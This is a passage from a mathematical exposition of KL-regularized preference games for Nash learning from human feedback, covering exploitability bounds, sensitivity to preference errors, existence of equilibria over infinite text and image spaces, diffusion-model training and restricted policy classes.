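The price of the penalty is that some rivals may beat π_τ more than half the time, though a single response y exceeds 1/2 by at most τ log(1/μ(y)). Averaging over responses and using Kang's identity gives a similar bound for any rival policy ρ:

P(ρ ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ KL(ρ‖μ).

The exploitability of π_τ is therefore at most τ times the largest value of log(1/μ(y)). Jacob and colleagues prove this bound for two-player zero-sum games. With a uniform reference over n responses, the bound is τ log n. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use the uniform case to turn an algorithm for the regularized game into one for the unregularized game, by choosing τ small enough for the accuracy they want.

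The table gives the highest win rate that the bound allows a single response.

| Reference probability of the response | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 54% |
| One in a million | no limit | 61% |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | no limit | no limit |

The bound is usually loose. In the two-response example with μ(a) = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, always giving a wins 56% of comparisons, well below 66%. The exact win rate is

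P(y ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) − τ KL(π_τ‖μ),

and the bound replaces π_τ(y) with 1 and drops the last term.

The bound is uninformative for very improbable responses, because it exceeds 1 once μ(y) is below exp(−1/(2τ)). At τ = 0.008 that threshold is about 7 × 10⁻²⁸. If each token has probability 1/2 under the reference, a response falls below the threshold at about 90 tokens. For the bound to guarantee that such a response of 200 tokens wins at most 51% of comparisons, τ must be below about 0.00007. A uniform reference over all token sequences makes the bound weaker still, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log n for 200-token sequences is about 2,160.

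The bound for policies is more useful, because a rival can spread its probability over many improbable responses and stay fairly close to μ. If a rival draws n responses from the reference and picks one by any rule, it gives no response more than n times the reference probability, so its KL divergence from μ is at most log n. At τ = 0.008, a rival that picks the best of 100 samples therefore wins at most 53.7% of comparisons with the equilibrium. For long text, the theorem protects against rivals that filter the reference model's output, but it gives little protection against one that has found a brilliant (or deceptive) answer that the reference would almost never write.

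Exploitability is also a worst-case measure, so a small penalty needn't make a policy weaker against the opponents it meets. Jacob and colleagues tested their method in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, limiting the search to 30 likely actions per player. With a penalty strength of 0.001, their program scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. Their exploitability theorem doesn't cover a seven-player game, and the other players' human-like habits may explain part of the gain.

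### When the preferences contain errors

A trainer never has the true preference function, only an estimate. Let P and Q be two preference functions that differ by at most ε on every pair of responses. Let π and ρ be their equilibria, with the same μ and τ. Applying Kang's identity once in each game and adding the results gives

Q(ρ ≻ π) − P(ρ ≻ π) = τ[KL(ρ‖π) + KL(π‖ρ)].

Write D for the difference Q − P. Both preference functions score any policy at 1/2 against itself, so D(π, π) = 0, and the left side equals

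D(ρ, π) − D(π, π) = Σ [ρ(y) − π(y)] D(y, π) ≤ ε‖ρ − π‖₁.

Here ‖ρ − π‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no response in common. Pinsker's inequality says that each KL divergence is at least half the squared L1 distance, so the right side of the first equation is at least τ‖ρ − π‖₁². Combining the two bounds and dividing by ‖ρ − π‖₁ gives

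‖ρ − π‖₁ ≤ ε/τ.

The EGPO paper by Zhou and colleagues contains the identity, the cancellation and Pinsker's inequality as separate lemmas in its convergence proof.

The proof uses only D(y, π), the average error of each response y against the equilibrium π. Independent errors on individual pairs may partly cancel in this average if π spreads its probability widely, but systematic errors won't, such as those of a preference model that overrates long answers.

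A maximal lottery has no such guarantee. With two responses, it jumps from always giving a to always giving b when the margin goes from positive to negative. With a uniform reference and margins of +0.01 and −0.01, the regularized equilibrium gives a with probability 0.525 and 0.475 respectively at τ = 0.1, and 0.777 and 0.223 at τ = 0.008. At τ = 0.001, it gives a almost always for the positive margin and almost never for the negative one, much like the maximal lottery.

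In the large version of the square, one voter in 4,001 decides between two nearly opposite maximal lotteries, but a large enough penalty limits that voter's effect on the regularized equilibrium. Changing the voter's ranking from abcd to bcda changes three of the win rates by 1/4001 each, so ε is about 0.00025. At τ = 0.008, the L1 distance between the two regularized equilibria is at most 0.031, so at most 1.6% of the probability moves. At τ = 0.0001, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because the L1 distance between two distributions is never more than 2.

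The reference determines how the equilibrium splits probability between *exactly* tied responses at every τ, but between nearly tied responses only while τ is large compared with the margin. For example, suppose that 101 annotators choose by coin toss between the earlier wordings a and a', which have reference odds of 3 to 1. The table gives a's share of the two wordings' combined equilibrium probability.

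| τ | Exact tie | a' wins 51–50 | a wins 51–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| 0.008 | 75% | 62% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 75% | 2% | 99.8% |

Every cell has exactly one equilibrium, but in the bottom row one meaningless vote almost entirely determines which wording users see. Uniqueness is therefore a weak guarantee when τ is tiny. It ensures that two trainers with identical preference data, references and penalties have the same target, but trainers who hire different annotators may have nearly opposite targets.

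More data reduces the error only slowly. Estimating the preference for a single pair to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 independent judgments, and at τ = 0.008 an error of that size allows an L1 distance of up to 1.25. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires an error of at most 0.0008, or about 1.5 million judgments per pair. Preference models need far fewer judgments per pair because they share information between pairs, but I know of no reason to expect their errors to be anywhere near that small.

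Kang describes a related contrast for reward models. If the best response always leads the others by at least a fixed gap, the expected loss from choosing the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, n. In existing guarantees for learning the whole KL-regularized policy, the error falls only in proportion to 1/n. The faster rate depends on the gap, so it does not apply when the top responses are nearly tied.

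Errors in the preferences affect win rates much less than they affect the policy itself. If π is a maximal lottery for an estimate Q that is within ε of the true preferences, no response beats π more than 1/2 + ε of the time under the true preferences. A developer can therefore tolerate jumps in the policy if they care only about it being hard to beat, but not if they care which answers people receive.

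The effect of changing the reference is easier to bound, because the bound doesn't depend on τ. If we replace μ with μ' and repeat the calculation, the L1 distance between the two equilibria is at most the largest value of |log(μ(y)/μ'(y))|. If no response's reference probability changes by more than a factor of 1.1, the equilibrium moves by at most about 0.095, even when τ is tiny. But small changes accumulate over long responses. A 1% increase in the probability of each of 200 tokens can multiply the probability of the whole response by about 7.

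The choice of τ is a tradeoff between exploitability and stability. Lowering τ reduces the bound on a response's advantage, τ log(1/μ(y)), but raises the bound on the policy's movement, ε/τ. The product of the two bounds is ε log(1/μ(y)) for every τ. Suppose we want no response with a reference probability of 1% or more to win more than 55% of comparisons, and we want errors in the preferences to move the equilibrium by at most 0.1. To guarantee both with these bounds, τ can be at most about 0.011, so the preference function has to be accurate to about 0.001. With larger errors, the bounds can't guarantee both for any τ.

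## Infinite and continuous response spaces

The existence proofs so far assume a finite list of responses, as do most papers on preference games, including *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. With infinitely many responses, the unregularized game may have no equilibrium, but the regularized game still has exactly one for every τ > 0. This result requires only that the preference function be measurable, so that averages over policies are defined.

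### Which response sets are infinite

The set of texts with no length limit is countably infinite, since we can list the one-token texts, then the two-token texts, and so on. Images, sounds and a robot's movements are usually represented as vectors of real numbers, so they form continuous sets. On these sets the reference policy typically has a density, so each single response has probability zero.

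Capping the length of texts makes the response space finite, so all the earlier theorems apply. But the bound τ log(1/μ(y)) on a response's advantage is already uninformative for typical 200-token texts at τ = 0.008, and it is generally weaker for longer texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹ or less. The bound for that text is at most 0.01 only if τ is below one in a million. At that τ, the preference function would have to be accurate to about one part in ten million to guarantee that its errors move the equilibrium by at most 0.1 in L1 distance.

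The set of possible digital images is also finite, but too large for that to help. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and if each has 256 levels, the number of possible images has almost 1.9 million digits. If the reference gives infinitely many responses positive probability, there is no smallest positive probability, because the probabilities add up to 1. A useful theory therefore can't depend on the smallest reference probability.

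### What fails without a penalty

Suppose that responses are real numbers and the larger one always wins. For any policy π and any small ε > 0, there is a number M large enough that π gives M or more with probability below ε, so a rival that always gives M wins more than 1 − ε of the time. The highest win rate a player can guarantee is therefore 0, and the lowest upper bound a player can enforce on the opponent's win rate is 1. Because these two numbers differ, the game has no value and hence no equilibrium.

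The same problem arises with whole numbers, so the example also applies to text. If a judge always prefers the longer of two texts, any policy loses to one that writes long enough texts. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) describes the underlying problem for games with infinitely many moves. It gives a one-player game that has no equilibrium because the payoff never attains its supremum. In that game, a sequence of better and better plays converges to a play that is worse than all of them. For text, the sequence would consist of longer and longer answers, and its limit would be an answer that never ends.

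The classical remedy is a theorem that Glicksberg proved in 1952. It guarantees an equilibrium if the action sets are compact and the payoff is continuous (as stated in Lu, 2022, *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games*). For a preference game, we can prove this with finer and finer grids of responses. Each grid gives a finite game, which has an equilibrium by von Neumann's theorem. Compactness ensures that some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a policy π, meaning that the average of every continuous function converges to its average under π. No response on a grid beats that grid's equilibrium policy, so if the preference function is continuous, no response in the whole set beats π.

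Without KL regularization, an equilibrium may not exist if the response set isn't compact or preferences aren't continuous. The set of texts of unbounded length isn't compact. Even on a compact set, discontinuous preferences can rule out an equilibrium. Suppose responses are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the larger one wins, except that 1 loses to everything else. For any policy, some number just below 1 beats nearly everything the policy produces, so no policy is an equilibrium. Preferences are discontinuous at 1 because always giving 1 − 1/n converges to always giving 1 as n grows, but the first policy beats the response 1/2 for every n above 2, while the second loses to it.

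A judge that always picks a winner between different responses does not satisfy the continuity premise on any continuous response set. Each response scores 1/2 against itself, so continuity requires very similar responses to nearly tie, but this judge gives one of them a score of 1. A Bradley-Terry model with a continuous reward satisfies the premise. A discontinuous game may still have an equilibrium. For example, if 1 beats every other response in the last example, always giving 1 is an equilibrium.

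Sion and Wolfe gave a subtler counterexample in *On a Game without a Value* (1957). The first player picks x and the second picks y, both between 0 and 1. The first player's payoff K(x, y) is −1 if y exceeds x by less than 1/2, 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The first player can guarantee only 1/3, but the second can't hold the first below 3/7.

Their game isn't symmetric, but we can turn it into a preference game by letting each response be a pair of numbers, one for each role:

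P((x, y) ≻ (x', y')) = 1/2 + [K(x, y') − K(x', y)]/4.

The most a policy can guarantee is then 1/2 + (1/3 − 3/7)/4 = 10/21, or about 0.476. Every policy therefore has rivals that beat it 52.4% of the time, or arbitrarily close to that. So the unregularized game can lack an equilibrium even with an ordinary-looking judge, since the response set here is a square, which is compact, and every preference probability is a multiple of one eighth.

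### Why the penalty restores existence

In an infinite game, a policy can stay within the support of μ and still have infinite KL divergence from μ, so the support condition we used for finite games is not enough. For example, if μ is a normal distribution, the Cauchy distribution has the same support, but its tails are so much heavier that its KL divergence from μ is infinite. If both players used it, the payoff would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. We therefore allow only policies with finite KL divergence from μ. This doesn't rule out any best replies, since a best reply never has an infinite penalty.

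The earlier best-reply formula still applies, with integrals in place of sums, so a best reply's density relative to μ again lies between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ). Let C be the set of policies whose densities satisfy these bounds. Every best reply belongs to C, so every equilibrium policy does too.

C is convex. It is also compact if we say that policies πₙ converge to π when the average of every bounded measurable function, continuous or not, converges. This is because the bounds make the densities of policies in C a closed, bounded, convex set of square-integrable functions. The set of all policies isn't compact in this sense. In the larger-number game, the bounds stop probability from escaping to infinity, because a policy in C gives numbers above M with at most exp(1/τ) times the probability that μ does, and this upper limit goes to zero as M grows.

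The best-reply map T is continuous on C. Suppose that πₙ converges to π, and fix a response y. The score P(y ≻ πₙ) is the average of a bounded function of the opponent's response, so it converges to P(y ≻ π) even if the preferences are discontinuous. The exponentials of the scores therefore converge too. Since they are bounded, their average under μ, the normalizing constant Z, converges by the dominated convergence theorem, and T(πₙ) converges to T(π).

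The Schauder–Tychonoff theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to compact convex sets like C, so there is a policy π* in C with T(π*) = π*. Kang's identity still holds for every allowed policy, so π* is an equilibrium and, as in the finite case, the only one. Sion's minimax theorem gives another proof. On C, the divergences are finite and the payoff is semicontinuous in each policy, so a saddle point exists there, and no best reply lies outside C.

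The density of π* is unique only up to sets of μ-probability zero, since changing a density on such a set changes no probabilities. For the same reason, the judge's preferences about responses in such a set do not affect the equilibrium. For example, if the reference has a density on the space of images, a single image that beats every other has no effect on the equilibrium, because no allowed policy can produce that exact image with positive probability.

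### What earlier papers prove

The closest published result appears to be by Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2023), in *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow*. They study two-player games on any subsets of Euclidean space, compact or not, with KL penalties towards fixed reference densities. They prove existence and uniqueness for payoffs that are convex in one player's distribution and concave in the other's, and they discuss the case where the payoff is the average of a bounded function, as it is in a preference game. Because their reference distributions have densities, text needs a separate argument, whereas the proof above covers text and images together.

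An earlier theorem, from *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021), makes stronger assumptions, requiring compact spaces and a continuous payoff. The game penalizes each player for low entropy, which on a compact space is the same as penalizing KL divergence from the uniform distribution, up to a constant. The proof also shows that best replies vary continuously and then applies a fixed-point theorem. But it uses the same kind of convergence as Glicksberg's theorem, which only guarantees that the averages of continuous functions converge. The payoff therefore has to be continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover a judge that always picks a winner. Later papers often quote this theorem, including *Provably Convergent Quasistatic Dynamics for Mean-Field Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ma and Ying, 2022).

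With an entropy penalty alone, no best reply exists on the whole real line, even though preferences are bounded. Its density would have to be proportional to exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ), which is at least 1 everywhere and so has an infinite integral. Penalizing KL divergence from a proper probability distribution instead avoids this problem.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, a natural learning process may not find it. In a continuous space, an algorithm can change how often it gives each response or gradually move the responses themselves. Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2024), in *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropic mean-field min-max games*, analyse an idealized process of the first kind. They prove that if the starting policies are comparable to the references, the players' total KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt), where t is time. This bound halves about every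 87 units of time at τ = 0.008, and about every 7 at τ = 0.1.

Processes that move responses are less reliable. Langevin descent–ascent shifts each response in the direction that improves its score and adds random noise. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent–ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for smooth payoffs on a torus, the process converges to the unique equilibrium if it starts close enough. The paper also reports a 2026 counterexample by Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien in which the process oscillates forever and never reaches the game's only equilibrium.

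### The larger-number game with a penalty

With a penalty, we can solve the larger-number game exactly. Let G(y) be the probability that the reference gives a number of at most y, and assume that G has no jumps. Let F(y) be the same probability for the equilibrium. The score of y against the equilibrium is F(y), so the fixed-point equation becomes

dF = exp(F/τ) dG / Z.

Moving the exponential to the left and integrating gives τ(1 − exp(−F/τ)) = G/Z. Both F and G reach 1 at the top, which determines Z, and

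F = −τ log(1 − (1 − exp(−1/τ)) G).

F depends on y only through G(y), so the spacing of the numbers doesn't matter. The table uses a standard normal reference, but only its third column depends on that choice.

| τ | Probability below the reference median | Equilibrium median, in standard deviations | Win rate against the reference | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.62 | 66% | 0.16 |
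| 0.1 | 0.069 | 2.47 | 90% | 2.70 |
| 0.008 | 0.006 | 10.9 | 99.2% | 57.7 |

For any fixed number y with G(y) < 1, F(y) is at most −τ log(1 − G(y)), which goes to zero as τ does. All the probability escapes to infinity, so the policies do not converge to any policy.

The text version of the game gives an extreme example. Suppose the judge always prefers the longer text and the reference stops with probability 1/500 after each token, so its texts have a median length of about 350 tokens. At τ = 0.008, the equilibrium spreads its lengths almost evenly between 0 and 62,500 tokens. Halving τ doubles the upper end. If we instead cut all texts off at 4,096 tokens, only about 0.03% of reference texts reach the limit, but almost all equilibrium texts do. A cap guarantees that an equilibrium exists even without a penalty, but in this game the cap largely determines what that equilibrium is.

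Part of the limit theorem from the finite case still holds. If some policy with finite KL divergence from μ loses to no allowed rival, the earlier argument shows that π_τ converges to the policy of this kind closest to μ as τ falls. If no such policy exists, the KL divergence of π_τ from μ grows without bound. The probability may then escape to infinity, as it does here, or concentrate near a point. With a uniform reference on the numbers from 0 to 1, F is the same function of G, and the equilibrium concentrates near 1. Always responding with 1 is an equilibrium of that unregularized game, but its KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

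Lascu and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that the value of the regularized game converges to the value of the unregularized game, given an equilibrium of the latter. The larger-number game shows why that premise matters. Its regularized value is 1/2 for every τ and so converges to 1/2, yet the unregularized game has no value. (Their 2024 paper credits the earlier one with a stronger limit result, Γ-convergence of the payoffs. The 2023 paper now says that this attribution is wrong.)

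### Rivals that always give the same response

In the larger-number game, a rival that always gives one huge number beats the regularized equilibrium almost every time, at any penalty strength. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the game excludes such a rival for having infinite KL divergence from a reference with a density. But the exclusion doesn't change which answer a user would prefer when comparing the model's answers with that number.

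If preferences vary smoothly, we can bound the success of single responses too. Suppose that moving a response by a distance δ changes its win rate against any opponent by at most Lδ. Instead of always giving y, a rival could draw from the reference but keep only responses within δ of y. Let B be that neighbourhood. This rival's KL divergence from μ is log(1/μ(B)), so the earlier bound for policies applies to it, and y itself does at most Lδ better:

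P(y ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + Lδ + τ log(1/μ(B)).

This bound uses the probability of a neighbourhood instead of the probability of a single response. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove the same type of bound for entropy-regularized games on compact spaces, in terms of the volume of a small ball.

The neighbourhood's probability shrinks quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose the reference is uniform on a torus with d coordinates, each running from 0 to 1, and moving every coordinate by up to δ changes a win rate by at most δ. To guarantee that no response wins more than 55% of the time, we can set δ = 0.025. The neighbourhood then has probability 0.05 to the power d, and τ must be below about 0.0083/d. This limit is an ordinary penalty strength in one dimension, but it is about 10⁻⁸ for a vector of 786,432 numbers. Real references concentrate on plausible images and may allow a much larger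 τ near those images, but for an image unlike anything the reference produces, the required τ could be even smaller.

### Payoffs without an upper limit

The existence proof depends on scores being bounded. A trainer might skip the preference probabilities and have the players compete on raw reward, with payoff r(y) − r(y') before the KL penalties. Let r(y) = y², and let the reference be a standard normal distribution. If a player uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, the part of the payoff under that player's control is

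v − τ(v − 1 − log v)/2 = (1 − τ/2)v + (τ/2) log v + τ/2.

For τ of 2 or less, this grows without limit as v grows, so there is no best reply to any opponent and no equilibrium. For τ above 2, the best reply is a normal distribution with variance τ/(τ − 2), whatever the opponent does, so it is the unique equilibrium policy. Its variance is 3 at τ = 3 and 21 at τ = 2.1.

Ordinary RLHF with the same reward and penalty would fail at the same point, so the failure has little to do with competition. A best reply exists only if the average of exp(r(y)/τ) under the reference is finite. This holds for all bounded rewards, and also for r(y) = y with a normal reference, where the best reply shifts the mean by 1/τ. If we pass the difference y² − y'² through the logistic function, as the Bradley-Terry model does, the payoff becomes a probability again and the equilibrium exists for every positive τ.

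Papers on unbounded games restrict how payoffs grow. In *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm*, Cai, Mitra and colleagues (2024) assume that each player's payoff is strongly concave in that player's own action. With an entropy penalty, this gives a unique equilibrium on all of Euclidean space. They note that more general payoffs need a growth condition for best replies to be well defined.

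Conforti, Kazeykina and Ren (2020), in *Game on Random Environment, Mean-Field Langevin System and Neural Networks*, give such a condition. Each player's cost, excluding the entropy term, must grow at least as fast as some positive power of the action's size and no faster than another power. In the example with r(y) = y², the KL penalty adds τy²/2 to this cost and the reward subtracts y². The total grows only if τ is above 2, so the condition holds exactly when an equilibrium exists. For uniqueness, they use a continuous version of Rosen's monotonicity condition, which works for any number of players. Their existence theorem also assumes smooth costs, so it doesn't cover win-or-lose judges either.

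### Diffusion models as players

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the regularized game to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The paper limits the players to a class of policies, such as those with the same support as the reference, and refers to "the unique Nash policy" without proving that such a policy exists or is unique. Equal support doesn't even ensure that the payoff is defined, as the Cauchy example shows.

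The theorem above supplies the missing proof for an unrestricted game over images. But computing an image's probability requires integrating over every denoising path that leads to it, which is intractable, so Hu and colleagues treat the whole path, rather than the image, as the response. The judge's preference depends only on the final image, and the penalty is the KL divergence between distributions over paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between distributions over images.

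Replacing the image divergence with the path divergence doesn't change the equilibrium over images if the players can use any distribution over paths. The path divergence equals the image divergence plus the average divergence between the two models' distributions over paths to a given image. A player can make the second term zero by matching the reference's distribution over paths to each image, and gains nothing by doing otherwise. The paper's derivation sums over paths as if there were countably many, but integrals give the same update.

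Real diffusion models can't produce every distribution over paths. The distribution of the starting noise is fixed, and each step samples from a normal distribution centered on a value that a neural network predicts. To reach the equilibrium exactly, a model would usually have to change the distribution of the starting noise, and its steps might not be normal. The existence and uniqueness theorem doesn't cover a game restricted to the models that the network can represent.

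A further problem is that the proofs in this section all take the preference function as given, but the judge in the experiments does not define a fixed one. For each prompt, the model generates eight images, five scoring models rank them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks become the preferred and rejected examples. An image's average rank depends on the whole batch. Suppose that two scorers rank images a and b in opposite orders. If a third image falls between them in the first scorer's ranking but not in the second's, it tips the average towards the image that the first scorer ranked higher. So there is no fixed probability that a beats b, and if we average over batches, that probability depends on the policy that generated them.

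The method improves the generators according to the five scorers that supplied the training signal. On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original model in 78.5% of comparisons, averaged over those scorers, against 74.8% for an online version of direct preference optimization. A model with a high win rate against the original can still lose badly to another rival, as one that always gives y₂ in the three-response cycle would.

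## Prompts, restricted policy classes and multi-turn conversations

The proofs so far fix a single prompt and let a player choose any distribution over responses. A language model answers many prompts with one set of weights, and often answers several times in the same conversation. If its policy can treat each prompt independently, the earlier results apply to each prompt separately. If the model's limits prevent this, existence and uniqueness can both fail, and are guaranteed only when the set of available policies is convex.

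### One game for each prompt

A policy now has a distribution π(·|x) for each prompt x, and prompts come from a distribution ρ. Munos and colleagues average both the win rate and the penalty over prompts, so the payoff is

J(π, π') = Σ ρ(x) J_x(π, π'), summed over prompts,

where J_x is the regularized payoff at prompt x. A player's choice at one prompt has no effect on the payoff at another. If a player could gain δ at prompt x, then changing policy only at x would gain ρ(x)δ overall. So two policies are at equilibrium exactly when they are at equilibrium at every prompt with positive probability, and the single-prompt theorems apply to each of those prompts.

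The equilibrium policy therefore gets a payoff of at least 1/2 at every such prompt, which is stronger than getting 1/2 on average. The policy also doesn't depend on how common each prompt is, so two developers who train on the same prompts in different proportions are aiming for the same policy.

Munos and colleagues assume, "without loss of generality", that every prompt has positive probability. This is harmless in the proof, because we can delete zero-probability prompts from the game. But their uniqueness calculation multiplies everything at prompt x by its probability ρ(x), so any behaviour at a zero-probability prompt is compatible with equilibrium. If the training prompts include no French, a policy that answers every French prompt with gibberish can still be an equilibrium policy. A real network will carry over some of what it learned from other languages, but the equilibrium condition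 doesn't determine how.

Rare prompts are almost as free. Averaging Kang's identity over prompts gives

J(w, π*) = 1/2 − τ Σ ρ(x) KL(w(·|x)‖π*(·|x)).

Suppose a policy w differs from the equilibrium at only one prompt, which has probability one in a million, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium there is 50. At τ = 0.008, w loses only 0.0000004 in average payoff. The equilibrium is still unique, but no realistic evaluation of average payoff could distinguish the two policies.

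### Infinitely many prompts

Text prompts form a countable set, so a policy is a list of distributions and the analysis does not change. Prompts made of real numbers, such as images, can form a continuum in which each prompt has probability zero. The equilibrium is then unique almost everywhere, meaning that two equilibrium policies can differ only on a set of prompts with total probability zero. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, note the same limitation for best replies. They assume countably many prompts in their proofs for simplicity, but in one experiment they draw prompts from a continuous distribution over matrices.

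With a continuum of prompts, solving each prompt's game separately doesn't guarantee that the policy's probabilities are measurable functions of the prompt, which we need in order to average over prompts. Suppose there is no KL penalty and two responses tie at every prompt. We could give the first response on a non-measurable set of prompts and the second response everywhere else. Each prompt's game would be at equilibrium, but the probability of giving the first response to a random prompt would be undefined.

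Kang proves that if there are finitely many responses, and the preferences and the reference are measurable in the prompt, then the regularized equilibrium is too.

1. List countably many probability vectors q₁, q₂, … that come arbitrarily close to every distribution over responses, such as those with rational entries.
2. For each prompt x, measure how far the best-reply map T_x moves each vector on the list. For a fixed vector, this distance is a measurable function of x.
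3. For each n, choose the first vector on the list that T_x moves by less than 1/n. There always is one, because T_x is continuous and has a fixed point. The choice is measurable, because "vector j comes first" means only that j passes the test and all the earlier vectors fail it.
4. Let n grow. The chosen vectors can only accumulate at fixed points of T_x. There is just one, so they converge to the equilibrium at x, and a pointwise limit of measurable functions is measurable.

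The last step needs uniqueness because, with several fixed points, the chosen vectors could keep jumping between them and never converge. To extend the argument to texts of unlimited length, we apply it, for each n, to the game restricted to texts of at most n tokens. An equilibrium probability is never more than exp(1/τ) times the reference probability, so no probability is lost to ever longer texts as n grows, and the restricted equilibria converge at each prompt to the equilibrium of the full game.

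### Mixtures of fixed policies

Dudík and colleagues start from a finite set of policies, such as all decision trees of a certain kind, where each policy maps every prompt to one response. They treat each policy as a single "meta-action" and tabulate the average result of each policy against every other. This table defines an ordinary preference game, so von Neumann's theorem guarantees a maximal lottery over any such set of policies.

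The guarantee for a maximal lottery over policies holds only on average over prompts. Suppose there are two prompts and two policies, A and B, and A beats B with probability 0.9 at the first prompt and 0.1 at the second. If the first prompt comes up 60% of the time, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. The only maximal lottery then always uses A, even though A does badly at the second prompt. If the first prompt comes up 40% of the time, the lottery always uses B. A policy that could treat the prompts separately would copy A at the first and B at the second, whatever the proportions.

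The KL penalty can be applied at each prompt to the distribution of responses that a mixture produces. These distributions form a compact set, which is also convex because a mixture of mixtures is another mixture. If the reference policy can produce every response that the policies use, the payoff is continuous on this set and Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium. The uniqueness proof from strict concavity still works, because it compares two candidate policies with their equal mixture, which also belongs to the set. The equilibrium response distribution is therefore unique at every prompt that has positive probability.

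The weights on the policies may not be unique. Dudík and colleagues point out that a policy class may contain many identical policies, which could split their weight in any proportion. The weights can also vary when all the policies differ. With two prompts and two possible responses to each, a and b, the four deterministic policies are aa, ab, ba and bb. An equal mixture of aa and bb gives each response half the time at each prompt, and so does an equal mixture of ab and ba. With ten such prompts there are 1,024 deterministic policies, so the weights have 1,023 degrees of freedom, while the response distributions have only ten.

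If the developer draws one policy per user, a user could tell the two mixtures apart, because the first gives each user the same response to both prompts and the second always gives different ones. The payoff compares answers to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't depend on this difference. Penalizing the KL divergence of the weights from some reference weights would make the weights unique, but that is a different game with a different equilibrium.

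Restricting the class also changes the form of the equilibrium. By the best-reply identity, a policy's payoff against π' is lower than that of the unrestricted best reply T(π') by τ times the policy's KL divergence from T(π'). The best reply within a convex class is therefore the information projection of T(π') onto the class. In the earlier two-response example, where a beats b with probability 0.75, μ(a) = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the unrestricted equilibrium gives a with probability 0.753. If the players can only mix a policy that gives a with probability 0.1 and one that gives it with probability 0.5, the equilibrium puts zero weight on the first policy, although a KL penalty never removes a response when the class is unrestricted.

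The same reasoning covers any closed, convex class that contains a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference. For example, a developer might require that responses average at most 300 tokens over all prompts. This requirement links the prompts, so the game no longer splits into a separate game for each prompt. But an equal mixture of two policies that meet the limit also meets it, and the game still has a unique equilibrium.

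### Classes that are not convex

The minimax argument requires a convex set of policies, but the policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent usually don't form one. Averaging the weights of two such networks gives a third, but its response probabilities are not generally the average of theirs.

The three-response cycle with a uniform reference has no equilibrium, whatever the value of τ, if only the three deterministic policies are allowed. Each has a KL divergence of log 3 from the reference, so the players' penalties cancel and only the win rates matter. Every policy in the class loses to another with probability 2/3, so one player can always do better by switching. The uniform policy would be an equilibrium, but it isn't in the class.

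One might object that real networks change their probabilities smoothly and don't have to commit to one response. That alone is not enough. Let a policy have a single parameter, an angle θ, and give response yᵢ with probability

1/3 + 0.3 cos(θ − 120°·i), for i = 1, 2, 3.

As θ increases, the policies trace a circle around the uniform policy, and the favoured response moves from y₁ to y₂ to y₃ and back to y₁, each time to the response that beats the last. The win rate of θ against θ' works out as

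1/2 + 0.039 sin(θ − θ').

At τ = 0.1, the slope of the penalty around the circle is at most about 0.015 per radian, while the slope of the win rate at θ = θ' is 0.039. A player can therefore always gain by moving slightly ahead of the opponent, so no policy is a best reply to itself. This means the game has no equilibrium, because if two different policies formed one, the players' symmetry and the interchangeability of saddle points would make each policy an equilibrium against itself.

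Uniqueness can fail as well. For example, if responses a and b tie, the reference policy is uniform, and the class contains only "always a" and "always b", then every pair of policies from the class is an equilibrium at every penalty strength. In the full game, the equal mixture would do better than either policy because its penalty is zero.

A developer could restore convexity by storing several networks and drawing one at random for each response, but this means running several models instead of one. A class rich enough to come close to the unrestricted equilibrium also helps. If no rival at all can gain more than ε against some policy in the class, no rival in the class can either, so that policy is at least an approximate equilibrium. The circle has no such policy because every point on it is the same distance from the centre. Whether a large language model is rich enough in this sense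 is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between prompts.

Tiapkin and colleagues avoid the existence problem by defining the equilibrium over *all* policies and asking when a network's parameters can reach it. They note that the payoff isn't convex in the parameters, so nothing guarantees global convergence without further assumptions. Theirs are:

- a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the policy, at most G times as large;
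- the payoff against a fixed opponent is a smooth function of the parameters;
- the squared length of the gradient, plus an error term, is at least 2m times the most that any rival can gain against the current policy;
- any correction applied after a training step, such as clipping the parameters, doesn't make the policy easier to beat;
- the estimated gradients have little bias and limited noise.

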